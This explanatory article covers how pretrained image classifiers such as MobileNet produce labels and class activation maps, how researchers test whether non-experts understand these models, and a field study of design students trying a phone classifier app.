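# How well non-experts come to understand a pretrained vision model through hands-on testing and visual explanations

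## What an image classifier does and what a visual explanation shows

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one or more names for what the picture shows. Most of the classifiers in studies with ordinary users are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from labelled photographs which visual patterns go with which names. Training one from scratch takes a very large photo collection and a lot of computing, so developers publish finished models, called pretrained image classifiers, for others to reuse. Designers, healthcare workers and hobbyists can now build on these models without having studied machine learning, but they still need some idea of what the model can and cannot do.

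Non-experts can get an idea of how a classifier works by trying it out. *Explainability via Interactivity* (Wang and An, 2021) describes a web app that runs a pretrained classifier on a phone. The user photographs an object, and the app shows three names with a percentage beside each, plus red squares over the parts of the photo that contributed most to a name. Testing whether people who use such a tool come to understand the model correctly requires some knowledge of where the percentages and red squares come from.

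### From a photo to three names

The app's classifier is MobileNet, which Howard, Zhu and colleagues at Google designed to be small enough for phones and described in *MobileNets* (2017). It takes a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before and records how strongly each filter's pattern is present at each position. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to more complex ones. These patterns result from training rather than from engineers' choices.

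The stack turns the photo into 1,024 grids of numbers, called feature maps, each 7 squares by 7. Each map corresponds to one pattern, and a high number in its top left corner means that the pattern is strongly present in the top left of the photo.

The network then averages each feature map down to a single number, a step called global average pooling that *Network In Network* (2013) introduced. Averaging discards position, so a pattern counts the same wherever in the frame it appears. The last layer holds 1,024 weights for each name the model can output, one per feature map. It computes a name's score by multiplying each average by the matching weight and adding the results. MobileNet's label set is a fixed list of 1,000 names.

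Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into percentages. If $S_c$ is the score of label $c$, its share is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

where the sum runs over all 1,000 labels. The result is the confidence score that the user sees. In the documentation for the version of MobileNet that runs in a web browser, TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, prints a typical output: Egyptian cat 83.8%, tabby 4.6%, Siamese cat 2.4%. Three is merely the default number of labels to display. The other 997 labels share the remaining 9.1%.

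Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a toy model gives three labels scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first label gets 79%. Scores of −8, −10 and −10 also give it 79%, although all three labels now fit the photo far worse. A confidence score therefore measures how well a label fits compared with the other labels on the list, not how well it fits in absolute terms. A score of 79% also does not guarantee that the label will be right 79 times in 100. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark for this task, Howard and colleagues reported that MobileNet's top-scoring label was right for 70.6% of photos.

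### Choosing from a list when nothing on it fits

The shares always add up to 100%, so some label always comes first. Researchers call this division of every possible image among the classes the model already has the closed-world assumption. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review of the field, warns that such models make overconfident errors on objects outside those classes. An app can hide any label with confidence below some threshold. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) tested this on a network of the period and found that it helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of images made to fool the network.

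MobileNet's 1,000 labels, which come from a 2012 competition built on a subset of ImageNet, are an odd mix. They include 118 dog breeds but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) points out that there is no general label for "dog" or "bird". The model labels a dog of an unlisted breed as some other breed, perhaps a Chesapeake Bay retriever, and such a specific name suggests precision the model does not have. The food labels are more general, with "pizza" and "bagel" but no "pepperoni pizza".

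Sometimes no label on a classifier's list fits the photo. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet test photos from 625 of the 1,000 classes. The annotators found no correct label for 4.3% of the photos and more than one for another 37.9%. One photo shows a seabird in front of a mountain. Its official label is "breakwater", the annotators chose "albatross" and "mountain", and "seagull" is not on the list. The share of photos with no correct label is probably higher in everyday use, because the makers of ImageNet collected photos to match the labels, and someone pointing a phone at things in a kitchen doesn't select them that way.

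### How the red squares come about

The squares form a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which is an overlay marking the image regions that contributed most to an output. This one is a class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) obtained in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* by running the last steps of the network in a different order.

Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and let $N$ be the number of positions, 49 in MobileNet. The average of the map is

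$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

and the score of label $c$, with $w_k^c$ as the weight that connects feature map $k$ to that label, is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

Putting the first line into the second and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

The part in brackets has one value for each position. That is the class activation map:

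$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The label's score is exactly the average of its map, so the map is a full account of how much each position added to the score or took away from it. (Zhou and colleagues write $F_k$ as a sum, although they describe it as an average; *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the version with $1/N$. The two differ only by a constant factor. Both leave out the bias, a fixed number that some networks add to each score and that belongs to no place in the photo.)

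Suppose a network small enough to work through by hand has two feature maps, each 2 by 2 squares, and two labels, "mug" and "spoon". The weights on the two maps are 3 and 0.5 for "mug", and −1 and 2 for "spoon".

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Class activation map, "mug" | 12 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
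| Class activation map, "spoon" | −4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 3 |

The top left value for "mug" is 3 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 12, and the other squares are calculated the same way. The averages of the two lower rows are the scores. They match the direct calculation, 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 for "mug" and −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3 for "spoon". Softmax turns 4 and 3 into 73% and 27%.

A single photo has a separate map for each label. Zhou and colleagues show a building where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below. Wang and An's app lets the user switch between the maps of the three displayed labels, and a slider sets how high a value must be for its square to turn red. In the example, a threshold of 5 leaves one red square for "mug" and a threshold of 2 leaves two. The slider changes only the display, not the model. Each square covers a coarse 32 by 32 pixels, since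 7 of them span 224 pixels.

### What the map leaves open

To test whether the maps find objects, Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region. Each network was allowed five labels per photo, each with its own box. The best one, which was trained without boxes, failed on 43% of the benchmark's validation photos. The right label was missing from the five for only 13% of photos, so most failures came from boxes in the wrong place or of the wrong size. Such a box doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong, because the map is supposed to mark what contributed to the score, and for a dog that may be only the head.

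The larger gap is that the heatmap doesn't show which property of a region affected the classification. In the example, the top left square is the main evidence for "mug" because feature map 1 is high there, but the user can't see what pattern feature map 1 responds to. It could be a handle, a glossy surface, a colour or a shadow that often falls beside mugs in the training photos. A user who sees red on the handle will probably conclude that the handle's shape mattered, but the heatmap cannot confirm or refute that. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) describes this limitation as showing "where" but not "what".

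Each map is also made to answer only one of the questions a person might have. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) separates "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from "why dog?", and argues that users easily take a map made for one question as an answer to another. The answers can differ widely. In the toy network, subtracting the "spoon" map from the "mug" map gives 16, 0, −3 and −9. The bottom right square adds to the score for "mug", so the app would paint it red at a low threshold, but its difference of −9 means that it strongly favors "spoon" over "mug".

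### Other forms of explanation

Researchers have put several other kinds of explanation in front of users:

- Gradient heatmaps mark the places where a small change in the input, or in a feature map, would change the label's score most. Grad-CAM, the best known, uses these rates of change in place of the weights $w_k^c$, so it also works on networks that do not end in an averaging step.
- Relevance heatmaps start from the score and pass it backwards through the network layer by layer, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it.
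- Occlusion heatmaps come from covering part of the photo and recording how the score changes. Wang and An mention an earlier desktop tool in which the user does this by hand, dragging a grey square across the image.
- Concept scores address the missing "what". Fel's method, CRAFT, extracts recurring patterns from a model's internal values, illustrates each with image patches and estimates how much each one matters for a label.
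- Prototypes are typical pieces of training images that a network compares with parts of the new photo, so that the explanation takes the form "this part resembles that one".
- Similar examples are whole training photos that lie closest to the new photo in the model's internal features, usually with their labels.
- Verbal explanations give the reason in a sentence. They are the oldest form: Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, trace them to rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s that put their own goals and strategies into words.

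### Knowing how a model works and knowing when it fails

An explanation is supposed to improve the user's mental model, the internal picture of how a system behaves that they use to predict what it will do. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) emphasises knowing when an AI is most accurate and when it is most likely to fail. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a mental model as an understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and error boundaries. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024), using a formal definition from a 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues, describes the error boundary of a model $h$ as a function that maps each input $x$ and its output $h(x)$ to true or false, according to whether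 the output is correct. Nobody could hold that whole function in their head for a photo classifier, so a good mental model approximates it with usable rules, such as "unreliable in dim light".

The earlier material on feature maps and softmax explains how the model works, which is different from knowing what it will recognise. A reader who can recompute the table above understands how a class activation map works but still can't say whether MobileNet will recognise their own mug photographed from overhead. A child who has tested the model on photos of forty mugs may well be able to predict that without knowing what a feature map is.

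Some experimental evidence, from a writing task rather than image classification, suggests that people can learn more about how a system works without learning where it is weak. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that put a language error in two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a longer one that also explained how it works, and they did better on a quiz about its workings. But their letters contained more errors, and they accepted more of the flawed suggestions per word written. However, the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the pilot with eight people found a difference in the opposite direction. Any fluent reader could also spot the errors, so the experiment is more a test of vigilance than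 of knowing where a system is weak.

People can also lack both kinds of understanding at once. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes users who had worked with a classifier that judges from video whether a blood vessel is blocked. When asked whether they understood how it decided, 72% disagreed or were unsure, and the same share did when asked about the types of errors it made. Most thought it erred equally often on blocked and flowing vessels, including most of those whose version the researchers had tuned to favour one side. Saying that one understands a model is also different from being able to predict its behaviour, and the two need different tests.

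### How the vision models of 2026 differ

Most studies of non-experts and image classifiers used models built before 2023, with a label set like MobileNet's. By 2026 many people instead show their photos to a multimodal chat model, a language model that also accepts images and replies in free text rather than with a label from a fixed set. When Kisel and colleagues gave the seabird photo to GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, it replied "seagull". Chat models don't normally attach a percentage to their replies. They also have no row of weights for each label, so the class activation map formula can't be applied to them. Elisha and colleagues list newer heatmap methods for transformers, the type of network behind most chat models.

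A chat model acts as a 1,000-label classifier only when instructed to. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used three chat models this way, with prompts that included the whole list and told them to choose exactly one name, guess if uncertain and never mention uncertainty. Even with a similar instruction, in Kisel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave a name from outside the list for 5.3% of photos, and Qwen3-VL, an open model from 2025, did so for 10.5%. On the photos that no label fits, the rates rose to 16.4% and 24.2%. Both models have successors, so the exact rates are dated.

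Findings from older studies about the label set, such as how users react when an object's name isn't on the list, therefore apply only partly to chat models. It is still hard for users to know when the model will be wrong. On the relabelled photos, GPT-4o was right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for the best conventional classifier in the comparison, and a wrong answer in fluent prose comes without a low confidence percentage to warn the user.

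## How researchers test whether someone understands a vision model

Studies of explanations differ widely in what they count as understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers in which people evaluated explanations of machine-learning models. Participants rated their own understanding in 22 of the papers and did a task that tested it in 25, and nine papers used both measures. The most common subject of the tests was finance, with seven papers, followed by image classification, with three. Self-ratings and tests measure different things, so readers need to know which one a study used to interpret its results.

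### Asking people about the model

The simplest measure is a rating. Participants rate, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, how much they agree with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm", how satisfying an explanation is, or how much they trust the model. These ratings measure felt understanding, meaning how well people say they understand the model. Felt understanding matters because someone who feels lost will probably stop using a tool, but it is a poor guide to what people know. Rong and colleagues note that felt and actual understanding often disagree, and Li (2021), in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reports that in many of one group's user studies, simple heatmaps raised trust but left people no better, or even worse, at predicting the network's output.

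A higher trust rating is not always better. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, point out that it is good when users notice that a model is inaccurate and stop trusting it. They suspect that an explanation designed to raise trust could hide how capable the model is, and recommend measuring whether the explanation helps people do a task.

Researchers use interviews and written answers to study the content of a person's mental model, meaning what they think the classifier looks at. These methods can reveal beliefs that a questionnaire would miss. To score the answers, though, researchers need to know what the model uses, and usually they don't. One solution is to build a classifier with a known flaw. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used one that tells huskies from wolves by the background, so "the snow" is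 a right answer and "the ears" is a wrong one. Another is to alter the image. When heatmaps suggested that a classifier of chest X-rays relied on a printed character in the corner, Li's group gave it an image with only the character and a blurred chest, and it still classified the image as COVID-19. To score explanations of why a model made a mistake, Davis and colleagues propose that several researchers first code the cause of each error, such as a half-hidden object, check that their codes agree, and then compare participants' answers with them.

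A person's explanation of a model is an imperfect measure of how well they understand it. Someone who has just seen a heatmap with red on the handle can correctly answer "the handle" by reading it off the picture. Other people may predict a model's output well without being able to explain how they do it.

Researchers can also ask people to rate each of the model's capabilities separately, such as how well it recognises animals, small objects, or things in dim light. They then compare the ratings with the model's accuracy on photos of each kind. This shows roughly how well people understand the model's error boundary, which a single overall rating can't show. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* used a minimal version in its study of blood-vessel videos, asking people whether the classifier erred more often on blocked or flowing vessels. A rating of four out of five doesn't correspond to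 a particular percentage, so it is safer to score the order of a person's ratings than their level. The method covers only the capabilities that the researchers thought to list.

### Predicting the model's output

In forward prediction, participants look at a photo and predict what the model will output. They may predict only whether the model will be right or wrong, or they may do the harder task of predicting which label it will give. Label predictions are difficult to score with a label set like MobileNet's. If a participant answers "dog" and the model outputs "Chesapeake Bay retriever", the researchers have to decide whether to count the answer as correct. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by using only two labels per task. In a variant that Rong and colleagues call relative simulation, participants choose which of several images will get the highest score for a given label.

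The basic score is fidelity, the share of cases in which the person's prediction matches what the model actually does. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for photo $x$ and $g(x)$ is the person's prediction, then over $n$ photos

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of photos with } g(x) = f(x)}{n}$$

In the right-or-wrong version, $f(x)$ is whether the model's label was correct. Sensitivity is fidelity on the photos the model gets right, and specificity is fidelity on the photos it gets wrong. The always-correct baseline is the score a person would get by predicting that the model is right every time, which equals the model's accuracy.

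Suppose the model labels 16 of 20 photos correctly. One user says every label is right. Another doubts seven labels, of which three are wrong and four are right.

| | Always says "right" | Doubts seven photos |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers predicted as right | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Errors predicted as wrong | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Fidelity | 16 of 20 (80%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 75% |
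| Specificity | 0% | 75% |

The first user has the higher fidelity and knows nothing about the model's limits. The second scores one photo lower and would notice most of its mistakes. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, the three scores are related by

$$\text{fidelity} = a \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-a) \times \text{specificity}$$

A person therefore beats the always-correct baseline only if the errors they catch outnumber the correct answers they doubt. This gets harder as the model improves. If the model is right on 19 of 20 photos, there is only one error to catch, and doubting one correct answer cancels the gain from catching it. Specificity alone is no better as a measure, because someone who always says "wrong" gets 100%. Researchers need to report it together with sensitivity or choose the photos so that the model is right on half of them. With ten correct answers and ten errors, the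 first user would score 10 out of 20 and the second, at the same rates, would score 15.

Twenty photos are also too few to judge one person's understanding reliably. Someone who doubted seven of them at random would still catch at least three of the four errors about one time in ten.

Some published results omit specificity, but readers can sometimes calculate an upper limit from other figures. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants expected the system to be right in 67.3% of cases, although it was right in only 42.9%. Even if participants recognised every correct answer, they must also have expected the system to be right in 24.4% of cases where it was wrong. The system was wrong in 57.1% of all cases, so participants recognised errors in at most 32.7% of all cases, which limits specificity to about 57% (32.7/57.1).

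### Changing the photo and spotting mistakes

Someone may know which photos a model gets right without knowing what in a photo affects its output. Counterfactual prediction tests for this second kind of knowledge by asking the person how the output will change if the image is altered in a specific way, such as by covering a mug's handle. Rong and colleagues describe a related task in which participants alter the input themselves until they expect the model to give a chosen output.

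People easily conclude from a heatmap that the model needs the red region, and this kind of test can show when that is false. Li's group searched 5,000 ImageNet photos for small sets of regions that alone kept the network's confidence at 90% or more of its original value. About 30% of the photos had more than one such set with almost no overlap. Covering the red part of such a photo may change nothing, because the network can still use another part. When the group asked people to predict the network's behaviour on partly covered versions of these photos, ordinary heatmaps did not help. A diagram of how different combinations of regions affect the confidence raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, though people took 70% longer to answer.

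Covering part of a photo can distort a test. Li notes that the edges of a grey or black patch are themselves prominent features to a network, so the output may change because of the patch rather than what it hides. Scores can also be misleading if most of the changes in a test leave the label the same, because a person can then do well by always answering "no change".

In a third kind of task, participants see the model's output and judge whether it is correct. This is close to what users have to do in practice, but with everyday objects it requires no knowledge of the model, since anyone who can see a mug knows that "spoon" is wrong. Some researchers therefore use images of things that participants can't name themselves. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment on identifying tree species from a single leaf. People who saw only the model's answer did about as well as the model alone,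 which suggests that they mostly accepted its answers. Participants who also saw an explanation did better. Colin and colleagues describe another design, in which participants see four predictions at once, each with its own explanation, and pick the correct one. This tests how well explanations separate right answers from wrong ones, but a person could succeed at it and still be unable to predict how the model will handle the next photo.

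### Agreeing with a good model without understanding it

People and good classifiers both name everyday objects very well, so Li argues that high human accuracy can coincide with high model accuracy without any causal connection. If a person names 95% of objects correctly and the model names 80% correctly, they must give the same correct name for at least 75% of the photos, even if the person knows nothing about the model. A person can therefore get a fairly high fidelity score through belief projection, which means expecting the model to classify an image as they would. This fails when the model is wrong, because a person who just names what they see will rarely predict the model's wrong label.

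One response is to pick a task that people find hard, but such tasks are difficult to find. Li's group tried four categories of breast cancer cells, expecting people without training in biology to struggle. After brief practice, participants did almost as well as the networks, which left little room for explanations to help. Five similar types of seagull were hard enough, and visual explanations raised participants' accuracy from 56% to 72%. This shows that a network's explanations can teach people to classify birds, but it doesn't show whether people can tell when the network will misclassify one.

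Li suggests testing people on a series of networks with different levels of accuracy. A user who only names objects would give the same answers for every network, so their fidelity would fall with the network's accuracy, while a user who had learned each network's weaknesses would maintain higher fidelity on the less accurate ones. This experiment has not yet been run, and it would be demanding because participants would have to get to know several models and, as Li notes, their attention is limited.

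Colin and colleagues instead balanced the photos. In their husky and wolf task, the classifier got half of the examples wrong, so a participant who relied on knowing the animals would predict its answers badly. For a test on ImageNet, they chose kit foxes and red foxes because the network confused the two often enough to provide the errors they needed. With balanced photos, participants see the model fail unusually often during practice. Those who score well can tell its failures from its successes, but may not know how often it fails on ordinary photos.

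### Measuring what an explanation adds

To find out whether an explanation improves understanding, researchers need a comparison group. Davis and colleagues recommend giving everyone the same task and assigning a random part of the group to do it without the explanation. Colin and colleagues turned this idea into a score. Their participants went through three rounds. In each, they studied five photos with the classifier's output, either with or without a heatmap, and then predicted its output for seven new photos. The score after $K$ training photos is

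$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $\psi^{(K)}$ is the prediction of a person who saw explanations with the $K$ training photos, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same photos and outputs without explanations. The formula does not include the object's correct name. For example, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps of the husky and wolf classifier made 77.6% correct predictions after five photos, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no heatmaps, so Utility-5 is 1.39. The overall score for each type of explanation is the area under the curve of its scores for 5, 10 and 15 photos.

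The highest possible value of a ratio like this depends on the comparison group's accuracy. If people without explanations reach 55.7%, the score cannot exceed 1.80. In a task on leaves, they reached 78.6% by the last round, which limits the score to 1.27. Researchers can use the scores to rank heatmaps within one task, but a lower score on another task doesn't mean that people learned less about the model from the heatmaps.

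Participants saw no heatmaps during the seven test photos, because an explanation can give away the answer. If a method put a red dot on the left of every photo classified as "husky" and on the right of every photo classified as "wolf", participants who saw the dots would predict every output correctly but learn nothing about how the classifier works. Without explanations, they had to apply whatever rule they had worked out to new photos. They could look back at the training examples, so that the test didn't become a test of memory.

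Comparing people who see heatmaps with people who see none leaves one doubt, because colourful overlays might simply make people look harder at the photos. Colin and colleagues therefore gave a third group dummy heatmaps, which marked visually striking areas of the photo and took no account of the classifier. If the gain came from attention alone, this group would share it, but it did not. Its overall scores on the three tasks were 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94. Each participant belonged to only one group, which removed another source of error. In an earlier experiment of this type by other researchers, the same people saw the same cases first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have produced some of the improvement.

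### What recent method papers ask their participants

Papers that introduce a new kind of visual explanation now often include a user study. Five such papers from 2025 and 2026, mostly about conventional classifiers such as ResNet-50, show how much these user studies differ from the tests above.

Some researchers ask people to rate explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision, to rate heatmaps from three versions of a classifier. The first had ordinary training, the second was trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, and the third combined that training with a smoothing step. Participants rated whether each heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Mean trust was 2.02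 out of 5 for the ordinary version, 3.08 for the resistant one and 3.14 for the smoothed one. However, the ordinary version was the most accurate on normal images. On one of the two image collections, it scored 90.9%, against 80.5% for the resistant version and 80.8% for the smoothed one, and the gap on the other collection was similar. Participants thus put more trust in the versions that were wrong about twice as often on normal images. Those versions withstand misleading changes far better, but participants did not know which version was which, and their comments were about noise and how well the heatmap matched the object.

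In *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), 38 volunteers rated how interpretable a network's internal patterns looked. For each pattern, they saw the ten images that activated it most. Unlike many studies, *FaCT* included a control condition without the overlay that marks where the pattern occurs in each image. The overlay raised ratings on average, but the published comparison covers only patterns that scored low without it. Part of the rise may therefore be chance, since low scores tend to go up when other people rate the same patterns again.

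Other studies ask questions that have right and wrong answers but aren't about the model's behaviour. In *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), 58 people saw a photo with one concept highlighted, such as a bird's yellow beak, and chose the matching concept from five sets of examples. They were right 72% of the time with the new method and 58% and 34% with two older ones, where guessing would give 20%. This shows that people can recognise the concept in a new photo, which they must do before they can learn anything from it. However, someone could match every beak correctly without knowing whether the network would still classify the bird as a hornbill if the beak were out of the frame.

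The name of a task can also mislead. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) reports a "forward simulation" in which 43 participants saw photos masked according to the explanation and had to name the object. They succeeded 89.7% of the time with the new method and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. The term usually refers to predicting the model's output, but these participants were identifying what the photo showed. An overlay that traced the object's outline would do well with any classifier. With the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, an accurate heatmap would do badly, because it would keep the snow and hide the animal. Participants also compared explanations side by side, which is another form of rating, and preferred the new one in 60.1% of trials.

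In *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026), the explanation is a line drawing, for example of the wrinkles and raised eyebrows behind the label "surprised". Participants had limited time to recall the relevant concepts and infer the predicted label from the drawing, which fits the paper's aim of making explanations that people can read quickly. But the drawing program adjusts its strokes to bring the sketch closer to the predicted label, so the drawing contains the answer by design, like the red dot in the earlier example.

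None of these tasks has people predict a model's output for a new photo without the explanation in view, so none tests whether people understand the model. Cost is unlikely to be the only reason researchers leave this out, since Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one type of explanation on one task at about 50 dollars in payments to online participants.

### Language models as stand-in participants

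Researchers who want to compare dozens of methods under many settings need more participants than they can recruit, so some have begun to use language models instead. The language model reads a set of examples with a classifier's outputs and explanations, and then predicts the outputs for new examples. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found that language models can score well on this task while making little use of the explanations.

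The experiments used text classifiers, for example one that assigns biographies to occupations. The classifier got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. Stand-ins that saw only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples, outputs or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a stand-in has to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Balancing right and wrong cases therefore does not remove the confound when the predictor makes the same mistakes as the model. The same could happen with people if some photos fool both them and the classifier, so the scores of people who see explanations should be compared with those of a group without explanations rather than with 50%.

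Explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four language models, while the fourth showed the reverse pattern. The content of the explanations seemed to matter little. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "scholarship" and "professor", and another used "dentistry" and "teeth", but the two methods had identical average scores. Telling the stand-in to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues conclude that the stand-ins mainly solve the classification task themselves, but note that this doesn't prove the explanations go unused. The gains were clearest on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which is hard to solve directly.

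An existing remedy is to replace the class names with codes such as "Class_1", so that the stand-in can't answer from general knowledge. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the codes mean. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that only named the class behind each code, and it outscored every real method. Hiding explanations during the test doesn't prevent this, because the stand-in learns what the codes mean during training. They recommend including such a fake explanation as a check, testing on more of the classifier's errors, using several language models, and choosing tasks that the models can't easily solve directly.

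These stand-in language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so they were much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The experiment also did not involve classifying photos. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, or it might be even better at solving the task without them. A more basic difficulty for research on non-experts is that a language model has read far more about image classifiers than a design student usually has.

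## A field study of design students photographing their surroundings

People who try out a classifier on their own usually have nobody to choose the photos or score their predictions. Wang and An studied this situation in 2021 by giving their app to 30 industrial design students to use at home, then interviewing three of them about what they had photographed and what they had concluded about the model.

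### The app and the assignment

The students opened the web app by scanning a QR code and did not have to install it. They allowed the page to use the phone's back camera and waited for MobileNet to download. A button opened a short tutorial. After each photo, they saw the top three labels and could look at the heatmap for each.

Twenty-one of the students were studying for a bachelor's degree and nine for a master's. None had built a convolutional network or taken a course that covered artificial intelligence. They used the app at the start of a course module called "prototyping with AI", to prepare for a later task, adapting a pretrained network to their own purposes with Teachable Machine, a Google website for training small classifiers. Because of the covid-19 pandemic, the app was introduced in a video lecture, with examples of its use. The students were asked to try it on their daily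 surroundings and work out how the model functioned there. They were also encouraged to save screenshots and share interesting ones with each other.

Wang and An call the three interviewed students Jill, Ada and Sam. They analysed the interviews and screenshots with an affinity diagram, sorting separate observations into groups that seemed to belong together. The three resulting groups were collecting striking results, inferring what had caused a result, and experimenting to test a guess. Wang and An say these activities differ in depth of thought.

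### Collecting results and explaining them

All three students enjoyed looking for impressive or funny results. The model labelled Jill's TV remote control correctly with 100% confidence. Sam photographed a book with a chair on its cover, and the model's top label was "plunger", with 56.5% confidence. He found this funny but understandable because the two look alike. Jill said that collecting such examples helped her understand the model's capabilities and limitations.

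The lecturer had said that certain pictures from the internet could get 100%, possibly because the model had been trained on them, so Jill was impressed when her new photo got 100% too. The model could not have been trained on her photo, and one such photo is enough to refute the idea that only memorised pictures reach 100%, so Jill may have learned something true. But the idea she was testing came from the lecture, and another student might have seen nothing remarkable in the result. The figure is also easy to misread, since it is rounded and means only that no other label on the list came close.

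Striking results are also a poor guide to how often a model fails. Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 photos correctly, and a student keeps screenshots of five successes and 15 amusing failures. Only a quarter of the saved results are correct. Someone who keeps mainly impressive successes will get the opposite impression. Sharing screenshots adds examples but doesn't remove the bias, because other students also choose what to share.

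Some students suggested reasons for the model's errors. The model labelled Jill's photo of her hair clip next to some cables "snorkel", and she reasoned that the cables looked like a snorkel's tube. The model gave Ada's sports shoe 56.5% for "sandal" and 31.2% for "running shoe". She thought that the shoe's colour pattern had made the model treat its upper and lower parts as two objects, and that poor lighting had contributed.

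Both theories are plausible, but the students formed them after seeing the results, and people can usually find something in a photo that resembles the model's answer. Jill could have tested her theory by photographing the clip alone, the cables alone, and the clip next to something that doesn't look like a tube. If the cables alone also produced "snorkel", the clip was probably unimportant. Ada had two possible causes for her result, and a second photo in better light would have helped to tell them apart.

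The red squares could also have helped. Jill could have checked whether the squares for "snorkel" were on the cables, and Ada could have compared the maps for "sandal" and "running shoe". Wang and An do not report that either student did this.

The model can also give a wrong answer because its label set has no name for the object. MobileNet's list includes "hair slide" and "book jacket", so it had suitable labels for Jill's clip and Sam's book. It does not include "suitcase", the subject of Ada's next example. The app displays only three labels, so a student can't easily tell whether the right label ranked too low to appear or was missing from the list. Better lighting might help if the label is on the list, but not if it is missing.

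### Ada's suitcase and Sam's smartwatch

Ada photographed her suitcase from several directions. Wang and An count the pictures of its front as correctly classified, so they presumably accepted a related label. The model labelled the side view "forklift", and Ada concluded that it "doesn't seem to understand perspective". Her photos show only that the model mislabelled this suitcase from the side in this room, though her conclusion may well be true of such models. The handle, the wheels or something in the background could have led to "forklift". She could have checked by photographing the side against a blank wall and then photographing other objects from the side.

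Sam experimented more systematically with his smartwatch. He wanted to know what made the model confident that the object was a digital watch, so he took four photos from similar angles.

| Photo | Screen | Position of the watch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On his wrist | "Digital watch", 82.3% |
| 2 | Off | On his wrist | "Digital watch", 29.1% |
| 3 | On | Off his wrist | "Remote control" |
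| 4 | On | Around a bottle | Recognised as a digital watch again |

Sam first guessed that a visible clock face would raise the confidence. The first two photos fit this guess. Confidence in "digital watch" fell from 82.3% with the screen lit to 29.1% with it dark, and the odds of that label against all others combined fell by a factor of about 11. The dark screen may have lowered the score for "digital watch" or raised the score of another label that fits a small black rectangle, since either change would lower the softmax percentage. The photos also don't show which feature of the lit screen mattered, such as the digits, the brightness or the contrast with the case. A photo of the screen lit but blank would help to separate these.

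His second guess was that seeing the watch on an arm also helped the model recognise it. When he took the watch off, the model labelled it "remote control". This fits the guess, but taking the watch off also changed the background and may have opened or flattened the strap, and either of these could have changed the label.

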